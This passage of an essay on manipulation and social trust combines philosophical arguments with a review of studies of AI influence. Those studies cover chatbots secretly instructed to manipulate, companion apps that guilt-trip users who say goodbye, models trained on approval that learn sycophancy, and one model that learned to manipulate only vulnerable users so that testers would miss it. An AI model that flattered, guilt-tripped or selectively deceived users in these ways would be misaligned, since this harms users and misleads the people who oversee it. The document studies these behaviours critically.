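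The collapse of trust does harm other people. Tonya barely suffers from it, since following advice was worth only 0.04 to her by then. But the honest advisers have lost their influence through no fault of their own, and her sister may suffer too if she lives with Tonya and would have gained from the good advice. Once Tonya has stopped listening, a 39th manipulator does her no harm.

People also differ in how much they have to lose. For a frail patient who would lose 12 points by following bad advice, listening makes sense only if at least 80% of advisers are honest. She should stop listening once there are 21 manipulators, while Tonya should continue until there are 38. So in a real city, trust might disappear gradually, starting with the people who would be hurt most by a mistake, some of whom may also need good advice the most.

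Tonya can do better if she is able to check advisers. Suppose she can give up 0.5 points to find out whether an adviser is honest before she decides. If she always checks and follows only the honest advisers, she gets 3h − 0.5. With 20 manipulators that is 1.9, which is better than the 1.4 she gets by trusting everyone. With 38 it is 1.36, and she no longer has to ignore everybody. But she loses the 0.5 points even when the adviser turns out to be honest. This harm is probably more common than the collapse of trust. For example, an honest plumber has to collect references because some other plumbers are dishonest, and his customers have to spend time reading them.

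### When nobody finds out

So far, Tonya has known how many manipulators there are. Suppose instead that she believes 80% of advisers are honest when only 50% are. She keeps listening because she expects to gain 1.4 points each time, but she loses 1.0 on average. Her trust is misplaced, and she would be better off without it. But it hasn't fallen, so her answer to a survey question about whether people can be trusted would not reveal the problem.

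She could also trust too little. If she thinks only 50% are honest when 80% are, she ignores everybody and misses a gain of 1.4 each time. She may never correct this mistake, because she no longer takes the advice that would show her she was wrong.

Undiscovered manipulation, such as Irving's photograph, lowers nobody's trust, which is an obvious objection to the trust thesis. A defender could reply that such manipulation makes testimony less reliable, so people trust one another more than they should. That is true, and it is a harm even if nobody notices it. But it mostly harms people who act on the bad testimony, so it is again largely a harm to targets.

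The objection also overlooks manipulation that is meant to destroy trust. Othello stops trusting Desdemona because he hasn't discovered what Iago is doing. In Noggle's political example, legislators investigate the leader of a rival party for corruption. They know the charges are baseless but hope the investigation alone will make voters doubt his integrity. If nobody sees through this, he loses trust he deserved.

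Fullinwider retells a similar case from Bok's book. A recruiter was proud of her method for getting frank references, which was to make up a rumour, such as that a candidate took credit for other people's work, and see how the referee reacted. Fullinwider imagines a manager who gets such a call just as he is about to promote the woman it concerns. He denies the rumour, but some doubt remains, and he promotes somebody else. By manipulating the manager, the recruiter has harmed a woman she never spoke to.

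These cases best support the trust thesis because the person who loses trust is a third party, and the harm is separate from the target's loss and occurs whether or not anyone notices it.

Manipulators may lose trust in others too. If this effect, called "deceiver's distrust", is real, a lie can reduce trust even when only the liar knows about it.

### One more manipulator

Another objection is that a single manipulator can't measurably change trust among millions of people. In the model, each listener loses only 0.08 points per encounter with him, which nobody would notice.

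If 1,000 people each consult one of the 100 advisers every week, each adviser sees about ten of them. An adviser who turns to manipulation leaves each of those people 8 points worse off than honest advice would have, for a total loss of about 80 points a week. Small losses can add up, but these fall on only about ten people and may be easy to notice. The total is a good reason for him not to manipulate people, though it is the familiar reason that he harms his targets.

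His effect on trust is harder to determine. If listeners know the numbers, one more manipulator changes whether they listen only if he is the 38th. With 50 manipulators, each can truthfully say that people would have stopped listening even without him. Yet together they have made people stop listening to 50 honest advisers. Greenspan thinks manipulation shows why moral philosophy should evaluate the acts of groups as well as individuals. Doing so helps here, because the group has harmed the honest advisers even though no member's choice made the difference.

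This doesn't entirely excuse the individual, who usually doesn't know how many others there are. If he thought every number of others from 0 to 99 equally likely, he would have to accept a 1 in 100 chance of being the 38th. Some people also have much more influence on trust than others. Patients may think worse of doctors in general if a famous surgeon turns out to have invented his results, but probably not if a stranger lied to them about the price of a bicycle.

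Bok concludes that anyone who wants professionals to be free to violate common moral constraints has to justify it, and should consider the damage to trust as well as the harm to individuals. This seems right for professions, since a rule that lets all lawyers mislead people covers thousands of acts. The conclusion is much less useful to someone deciding whether to send a single manipulative text message.

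### Trust that deserves to fall

Bok thinks some caution is indispensable, and says that pure trust would be no better for us than pure oxygen. Caution also helps in the model. If half the advisers are manipulators, telling Tonya so saves her a point per encounter. Few people would object if Havel's greengrocer stopped believing official statistics.

How far trust falls is a poor measure of the harm manipulation does. A journalist who exposes a crooked charity reduces trust in it, which benefits people who were about to give it money. The charity did the harm earlier, when it gave them reason to regret trusting it.

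Exposing manipulators often makes people distrust those who haven't manipulated anyone as well. In the television interview *Sissela Bok*, Bok told the journalist Bill Moyers that news reports of someone doing a lot of deceiving cast suspicion on everyone else. She had heard people say they wouldn't vote because they had lost all confidence in public officials. She considered this "terribly wrong-headed", because she thought most officials were trustworthy. She also thought that bad examples are contagious. If so, a scandal can make people overestimate how many manipulators there are and also increase the number by encouraging imitators.

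Most of this is one well-informed person's impression. Bok's essay on lawyers cites a Maryland State Bar Association poll in which 80% of the lawyers surveyed thought that the public's increasingly negative view of the profession was a main cause of lawyers' dissatisfaction. That suggests the profession's bad reputation hurts honest lawyers. But the lawyers were giving their opinion on why colleagues were unhappy, and the poll doesn't show that deception by lawyers caused the public's view.

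Complaints that nobody can be trusted any more are even weaker evidence. Bok told Moyers that people have always thought standards were slipping, particularly once they reach middle age. They become more hesitant when asked, for example, whether the golden age was during slavery or was so wonderful for women.

Exposing a deception doesn't always reduce trust in the deceiver. Moyers asked Bok about Oliver North, who had admitted deceiving Congress in the Iran-contra affair and had become a hero to many Americans. Bok thought enough people didn't care if he lied to Iranians or to members of Congress, and identified with him rather than with the people he deceived. She warned that people who approve of lies told for their own side may be lied to next. If they still trust the liar then, their trust will be misplaced, even though they knew he had deceived others.

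To show how much exposing a manipulation harms third parties, researchers would have to tell some people about it, not tell similar people, and compare how far both groups relied on someone who had nothing to do with it. If people only became warier of the manipulator, that would be sensible caution. Comparing countries is less conclusive. If people in countries with more corruption trusted one another less, corruption might have reduced their trust, but people who can't trust strangers might also turn to bribes and family connections to get things done.

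### Manipulation as a social lubricant

Cohen's view that manipulation isn't even typically bad also challenges the idea that it wears away social trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers it manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that people can deal with each other more easily, and he says the same of many ways of smoothing over awkwardness and miscommunication. He calls such manipulation a "social lubricant" and argues that it makes cooperation possible where rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse.

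If he is right, some manipulation increases social trust. In the earlier example, the host pretends to have forgotten everyone's name, and the shy guest relaxes, has a good conversation and is a little more willing to talk to strangers at the next party. If most strangers at parties are friendly, the guest was too wary before, and the trick has made his trust more accurate.

Some of the best-known social lubricants don't mislead anyone. A review of Bok's book in The New York Review of Books mentions people who sign letters "yours sincerely" without feeling especially sincere, but readers know how little the phrase means. The review also mentions telling someone who is ill that he is looking better. Although this seems harmless too, he may want to know whether it is true. If his visitors say it however he looks, he can't learn from them when he really does look better, though they may reasonably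 think that cheering him up is worth that loss.

According to the review, Bok worries that people class many lies as white lies that are more than that, including lies told on the spur of the moment. Someone who falsely tells her boss that a report is nearly finished may think she is being tactful, but her boss may then promise it to a client by Friday.

Under Bok's test for justified lies, as Fullinwider describes it, a person tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative. He should then ask whether reasonable people in different roles and circumstances would endorse the lie if they knew about it, and if possible consult some of them. Liars find excuses too easily, and people who have been lied to hardly ever accept one, so neither can be trusted to judge alone. Most people would probably approve of the host. They wouldn't approve of the recruiter, and she might not either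 if she imagined another recruiter spreading rumours about her.

A lie that passes this test is also less likely to damage trust if it is discovered. But some tricks that pass the test work only while they are uncommon. If every host pretended to forget names and everyone knew it, the pretence would not comfort the shy guest.

Cohen (2025) extends his argument to public life in *On Manipulation in Politics*. He holds that some political manipulation isn't bad at all and would continue even in a realistic utopia. He defends its use in mobilising people, negotiating, ruling and keeping a society stable. He even defends it in political deliberation, where he thinks it is sometimes necessary to overcome people's unwillingness to take in information. For example, a negotiator might flatter a rival party's leader into looking at figures he would otherwise dismiss. If the leader then studies the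 figures and makes up his own mind, the flattery has made rational persuasion possible.

Noggle notes that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. One of his examples is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election, in which a small child counts petals just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would be likely to start a nuclear war. Such an advertisement might mobilise voters very well, but if it works by frightening them out of thinking about the candidates' proposals, their votes are weaker evidence of what they want from a government.

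Whether manipulation typically reduces trust depends partly on how broadly we use the word. If it covers every tactful pretence, most manipulation probably doesn't harm trust, and some strengthens it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argues that such a neutral use may suit some scientific purposes but leaves out the disapproval people usually mean to express when they call something manipulation. If we use the word more narrowly, the claim that manipulation typically reduces trust is more plausible, particularly where people act on what others tell them, as patients, investors and voters do.

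Even then, people don't treat every deception as evidence about everything else. A guest who finds out that his host remembered all the names will probably still believe him about when the last train leaves.

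## What studies show about the influence of AI systems

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so chatbots can influence far more people than one person can in conversation. They are also easier to study than people, because researchers can give one chatbot several sets of instructions, randomly assign participants to the different versions, and record every word. Most studies of chatbots' influence measure persuasion, meaning how far people's opinions or choices move. Some also count manipulative tactics, using varying definitions. Hardly any measure harm, and a change in belief isn't necessarily harmful, because people also change their beliefs when they learn something true.

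### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed what people believed and did.

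Some researchers call the use of manipulative tactics "process harm", whether or not the tactics work. This assumes that manipulation harms its targets even when it fails, which still has to be proved. Experiments can measure how often a chatbot tries to make people feel guilty, but they can't show that a failed attempt leaves anyone worse off.

Participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements to take. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. Another third chatted with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side without deceiving anyone or making up facts. For the rest, Gemini also had secret instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Everyone then gave an opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing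 a petition or staking a small bonus on their investment plan.

A second AI model found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies about public policy when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was only given a side to argue for. The tactics included appeals to fear, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions.

The first version changed only slightly more minds about policy, which suggests that the tactics were not the main cause of the changes. The table shows how many people who initially opposed the position they heard argued ended up supporting it, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues give.

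| Subject | Read cards | Gemini with a side to argue for | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The small differences between the two versions of Gemini in policy and finance could easily be due to chance. The difference in health is unlikely to be due to chance, so instructions to manipulate sometimes have an effect. Across the three subjects and four measures of belief and action, the two versions differed significantly in three of the twelve comparisons.

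People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to come to agree with Gemini, while those whose conversations contained attacks on some group, or on the credibility of sources such as the news, were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used appeals to fear mostly with people who were already resisting.

The count of tactics is also rough. The model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched people's judgements only 57% of the time on a harder set.

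A more basic limit is that nobody in the study talked with a chatbot that was simply trying to help. The people who didn't chat with Gemini read cards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a one-sided chatbot from the effect of being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the effect in finance may have been large because conversation helped people understand the funds. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts minds changed by good reasons as well as by manipulation.

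The study also didn't measure harm. The funds and supplements didn't exist, and the researchers told all the participants so afterwards. In the finance experiments, about 62% of people staked some of their bonus after talking to the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate, compared with 52% of those who read cards. This shows that people will act on what a chatbot tells them when a little money is at stake, but staking a dollar on a plan isn't itself a loss.

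### Advice with a hidden aim

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how a chatbot's hidden aims affect people who ask it for advice. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask OpenAI's GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as selling something or making the user depend on it, and were instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim.

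Before and after the conversation with a chatbot, participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Giving the chatbot a hidden harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the belief that aim favoured. Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but that figure counts changes in both directions and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim.

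Shen and colleagues also ran several automatic detectors of deception and manipulation on the conversations. Almost none of the scores were clearly related to how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which was only weakly related. As in the Google study, counting tactics predicted influence poorly.

Some of these beliefs are more likely to lead to harm than others. Someone who comes to think that risky investments are generally a good idea may well lose money, but it is hard to see how anyone would be hurt by believing another of the statements, that AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning. The researchers also measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so they can't say whether anyone still held the new ones a week later.

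A follow-up experiment tested whether warning people about manipulation reduces such influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot that always had a harmful hidden aim. About half of them saw warnings after its third reply. The warnings labelled manipulative replies, and users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted and read an explanation of the tactic and its aim. People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw none.

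This suggests that most of the influence depended on people not recognising it, which is what defining manipulation as hidden influence would lead one to expect. But a simpler explanation is that warning people a chatbot may be manipulative gives them a reason to discount everything it tells them, including good advice. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to show similar warnings to people talking to an honest chatbot.

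The warnings were also unusually accurate because they drew on the chatbot's plan for each reply, which people in ordinary life can't expect to see when a chatbot has a secret aim. When Smith and colleagues had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of human readers.

### Out-persuading experts

Chatbots can also shift people's opinions openly, by arguing for one side of a political question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policies. The humans included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

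In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, human debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than an ordinary chat about something else did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

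The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It normally wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. With these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

These results measure persuasion, which can be rational when it relies on facts. However, some participants may have been manipulated, because the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader, human or AI, had made things up.

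Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or people may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion, at least if the claims are true. The third looks more like manipulation, because thirty-seven claims that nobody has time to check would then persuade people just by being numerous.

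In the last experiment, the AI and 18 fundraisers tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People gave up real money, so this is better evidence about behaviour than a rating on a scale, but it is poor evidence of harm, since someone who gives twenty pence to a children's charity may be glad she did.

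When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation seems to do little or no lasting damage to people's opinions. A person who talks to the same chatbot every evening might be affected much more, but the experiment didn't test that.

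### Leaving a companion app

Some people talk to the same chatbot every evening. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an artificial friend or partner, and most of them make more money the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations and end each one with a farewell.

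In five of the apps, the researchers classed an average of 37.4% of the replies as emotionally manipulative attempts to delay the user, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and in others that it would suffer. In a few, it pretended to hold the user back physically. The sixth app, Flourish, whose company is legally committed to public benefit, produced no such replies. So companion apps don't have to do this, whether or not anyone at the other companies intended it.

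De Freitas and colleagues tested whether an AI companion's reply to a goodbye can keep people from leaving. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds if the companion mentioned that it had one more thing to say, and for 42 seconds if it begged them not to go, saying it needed them.

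People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger partly explained why people wrote more after the other messages. Guilt didn't explain any of the effect, perhaps because people felt they owed little to a companion they had met 15 minutes earlier. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in many they did so politely. One reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

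This is closer to manipulation than anything in the debates about policy. These people had decided to leave, and many stayed only to be polite to a program or to complain about it, which fits the idea of manipulative pressure fairly well. The exception is the promise of one more thing, which gives people some reason to stay, though a poor one if the companion has nothing to tell them.

The experiment measured a loss of about a minute of a person's time. The loss could matter more to a lonely person who stays on the app for two hours late at night after saying goodbye, but the experiment tested strangers in a single session. A further experiment found some evidence that the same tactics also harm the manipulator. They made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it, and clingy and controlling messages had the strongest effect. A company that measures only minutes of use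 wouldn't notice this harm until customers had left.

### How approval teaches flattery

Nobody has to tell a chatbot to flatter people. Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can arise from the ordinary way that companies train these systems:

1. A company collects people's judgements of the model's answers. They may choose the better of two answers or click a thumbs-up.
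2. Training adjusts the model so that it produces more answers of the kind that people approved of.
3. People approve of accurate answers, but they also like answers that agree with them, and they often can't check which answers are accurate.
4. So wherever agreement wins more approval than accuracy does, training makes the model more agreeable and less accurate.
5. The company also uses approval to judge whether the new model is better than the old one. Flattery raises approval, so the company may conclude that the model has improved.

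Suppose an old model deserves 7 out of 10 for usefulness, and users give it 7. A new model deserves 6, but it flatters its users and they give it 8. The company sees the rating rise by one point, although usefulness has fallen by one point. If the company trains the next model on the new ratings, it will reward the flattery again.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. The preference models that companies train to predict people's choices sometimes rated such answers higher too.

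In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users. It learned to win approval in harmful ways, such as encouraging a recovering drug addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the manipulation.

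The users in that experiment were language models, so no real person was harmed. The researchers had made some of these models approve of bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce if some people respond that way, but it doesn't show how many people do.

A few months later, in April 2025, real users encountered a milder case when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The training changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

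According to the account, OpenAI released the update because its routine tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It relied on the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval of OpenAI's model partly measured how well its flattery was working, so OpenAI was a little like a minister who misleads the public about a war and then reads the opinion polls. But the minister means to mislead people, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant to flatter anyone. If manipulation requires intention, OpenAI misled itself by accident, and the case doesn't show that manipulators harm themselves. If manipulation doesn't require intention, the case is better evidence that they do, because the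 flattery that worked on users also misinformed the company that trained the model to produce it.

The flattery didn't last, because users posted absurd examples of it and complained. A subtler model might have gone unnoticed for longer. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), found that training on human approval could make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making it any better at the task. People who checked its work under time pressure then accepted more of its errors. Users misled in this way would also be satisfied, so the company would get no complaints.

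Companies have since begun to test for sycophancy directly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy once they stop relying on users' approval to detect it.

### People outside the conversation

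If a chatbot tells Tonya that she was right to shout at her sister, her sister may lose the most. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the quarrel. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. These results show that people do reward sycophancy, which has to be true for approval to teach AI systems to flatter.

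This experiment has a better comparison than most, because both groups talked to a chatbot. But it measured only willingness to make peace, and the researchers didn't follow the quarrels to see how they ended. Being less willing to apologise also isn't always bad. If Tonya's quarrel had been with the partner who abused her, a chatbot that told her she was in the right would have been correct. The harm to other people depends on how often users are in the wrong, and a chatbot that hears only one side can't easily tell when they are.

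The trust thesis is about a wider effect, in which people stop believing true things. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure tended to have less trust in news on social media. If that lower trust extends to accurate reports, the video also harms honest journalists who had nothing to do with it.

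Fakes help create doubt that other people can exploit. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in which politicians dismissed true reports of their own scandals as misinformation. This won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but not when it was shown on video. The politicians were manipulating people by exploiting their doubt about what was real, though general suspicion of the news media would probably have worked too. As fake videos improve, real ones may become less effective against such denials than they were in this study.

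The warning experiment by Smith and colleagues comes close to testing whether people who learn about one manipulator lose trust in others. Participants rated AI assistants in general before and after the study. Their trust fell whether or not they had seen warnings, but the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen warnings. However, all participants had learned about the manipulation before the second rating, and there was no comparison group that talked to an honest chatbot. The fall in trust may also have been reasonable, if people had trusted chatbots too much to begin with.

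There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, but that real-world use of AI to manipulate people, though documented, was not yet widespread. AI manipulation has therefore probably not reduced public trust much so far, although the expectation of fakes alone might reduce it.

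For now, chatbots may be causing more misplaced trust than loss of trust. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. They trusted too readily, as Tonya does when she overestimates how many advisers in her city are honest.

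## Judging the influence of an AI system on its users

Researchers can measure how long a chatbot keeps people talking, but someone still has to decide whether keeping them was manipulation, whether it harmed them and whether to forbid it. These decisions are hard in a case like Tonya's. She talks to a companion app most evenings. At eleven she types "goodnight", and the app replies, "Already? I thought tonight was different." She feels a little guilty, stays for another twenty minutes and enjoys them.

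A language model, not anyone at the company, wrote that reply as one of several hundred farewells. An automatic test tried them on different users and kept the one that led to the longest conversations. The staff saw only that conversations had got longer. Tonya knows that she is talking to a program, and the app hides only why she received the reproach.

### Whether the reproach is manipulation

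The reproach is a poor example of hidden influence, since Tonya can read it and recognizes it as a guilt trip. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could point to the test that selected the reproach, which Tonya can't see. But then much advertising would also count as manipulation, because customers seldom know which slogans a firm tried first.

The reproach may count as manipulation even under some definitions that require an intention. The model may intend nothing, and no employee meant to make anyone feel guilty, but Marcia Baron argues that a reckless intention to influence people is enough. The company did intend to keep people talking, and it set up a test to find whatever worked without looking at what the test found. On Baron's view, the company may have manipulated Tonya even if the model can't manipulate anybody. Noggle's 1996 definition doesn't cover the reproach,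 because nobody gave Tonya's state of mind any thought.

Tonya's guilt may well be faulty, because it doesn't fit the facts if there is nobody for her to hurt by leaving. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman confiding in an old friend in a café, then reveals that the friend is a chatbot. He argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from a person, whether or not they believe that it does. So Tonya can feel guilty without holding any false belief, much as a filmgoer can fear a shark without thinking it is in the cinema, although the filmgoer doesn't change his plans because of the shark.

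On Noggle's later Mistake Account, whether the reproach manipulates the user also depends on how she decides, so the same words could manipulate one user and not another. If she thinks she ought to go to bed but can't bring herself to leave, the reproach has pushed her into acting against her better judgment. If it only reminds her how much she likes these talks, and she decides they are worth a tired morning, she has made no mistake.

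Two accounts can classify the reproach as manipulation without requiring anyone to have intended anything. On Klenk's indifference view, it is manipulation whatever Tonya feels, because the test selected it for its effect and not to show her a reason to stay. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson would call it manipulation if it works by getting around people's judgment, since the app would then use it partly because it does so.

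### What Tonya loses

On another evening the app just says goodnight, and Tonya decides on her own to stay for twenty minutes. She enjoys the talk just as much and is just as tired the next day. A hedonist has to say that the reproach did her no more harm than her own decision did.

A desire theorist would ask what she wanted. At eleven she wanted to go to bed, but by five past she wanted to talk, partly because of the app's reproach. Her wishes at breakfast are a better guide, because the app isn't influencing her then. Suppose it had a setting that removed the reproaches. If she would choose that setting at breakfast, the reproach goes against her wishes every night, including the nights she enjoys. If she would keep the reproaches because she likes to feel missed, a desire theorist could hardly say that they harm her. But she might keep them only because she never opens the settings, which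 wouldn't show that she wants them.

A harm that doesn't depend on a user's wishes would have to be something like damage to her ability to stop when she thinks it is time. One evening won't cause that, but after a year she may have sensibly learned to say goodnight at half past ten, or she may have stopped noticing that she is tired. Klenk warns that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose some of their capacity for independent judgment, but he doesn't measure this risk. To measure it, researchers would have to have the system answer some users' goodnights plainly and others' with reproaches for several months, then compare how well both groups slept and how easily they stopped other activities, such as watching television.

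Klenk also notes that some users grieve when a company changes the software, and the chatbot in his story once became forgetful and shallow for a while. The more Tonya's evenings depend on the app, the more a change to it can hurt her. She may also start to expect her sister to be as attentive as the app, which no sister could manage every night. A companion app that never reproached its users could have the same effects, though manipulation adds to them, mainly by making the conversations longer.

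### Who the manipulator is

The claim that manipulation harms the manipulator applies fairly well to the company. Its staff see longer conversations and conclude that users prefer the new version, but De Freitas and colleagues found that clingy farewells can also make users more inclined to quit.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake could be. With plain goodnights, users talk for 30 minutes a night and 4% of them quit each month. With reproaches they talk for 35 minutes, but 6% quit each month. After n months, the average number of minutes a night for each person who started, counting those who have quit as zero, is

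30 × 0.96ⁿ with plain goodnights, and 35 × 0.94ⁿ with reproaches.

A two-week test would show a gain of almost five minutes from reproaches over plain goodnights. Reproaches stay ahead for seven months and then fall behind. After a year, the figures are 18.4 minutes for plain goodnights and 16.7 for reproaches. The company is worse off even if nobody there notices, and the staff may blame a competitor for the missing users.

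This supports the claim that manipulators mislead themselves, but not the more striking claim that someone or something manipulates them. The staff reason sensibly from a figure they misunderstand. A company that kept track of who quit would avoid the mistake. If the owners planned to sell the app within six months, the reproach might make them a lot of money, as the fake concert ticket did for the swindler who took the next train.

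It is much less clear that manipulation could harm the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". This is only a possibility, and if a model has no interests to set back, manipulation cannot harm it.

Even if the companion's model has interests, manipulation harms it only if reproaching Tonya leaves it worse off. If the company trains the model on the farewells that succeed until it clings to every user, that might be bad for the model, but the harm would come from the training. Training with simulated users would have harmed it just as much without manipulating anyone.

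### One system and very many users

Partners and friends have always used sulks and guilt trips to keep people up late, but each does it differently and to only a few people. In the model of a city with 100 advisers, one more manipulator made little difference to anyone who hadn't met him. If all 100 advisers rely on the same system, a single change to it affects everyone who asks them for advice.

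Shared errors are a problem even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Suppose Tonya follows the majority of three advisers, each of whom is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, she will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three repeat what one system told them, she will be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement gives her no extra evidence. On average, the same number of advisers are wrong in both cases, but when the shared system is wrong, none of the three can correct the others.

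The reproach could spread in a similar way. If the app also reproaches Tonya's sister and all their friends, they have nothing to compare it with and may come to think friends normally say goodnight this way.

Small losses also add up. If a million users each lose ten minutes of sleep a night, together they lose about 167,000 hours. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue for studying harms too slight to concern the law, because low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. But the total can mislead, because ten minutes matter no more to Tonya when a million other people lose them too. A greater worry is that some of the million will be ill or will have to drive at six in the morning, so the lost sleep may harm them more.

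If a newspaper published the test results, all these users could learn about the reproach on the same day, and some would probably stop trusting companion apps that had never done anything similar. But the company could also remove the reproach from every conversation with one update, which nobody could do for a million human partners who sulk.

### Rules about harm and rules about methods

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the prohibition into four conditions, all of which have to be met:

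1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

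The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), calls the guidelines non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

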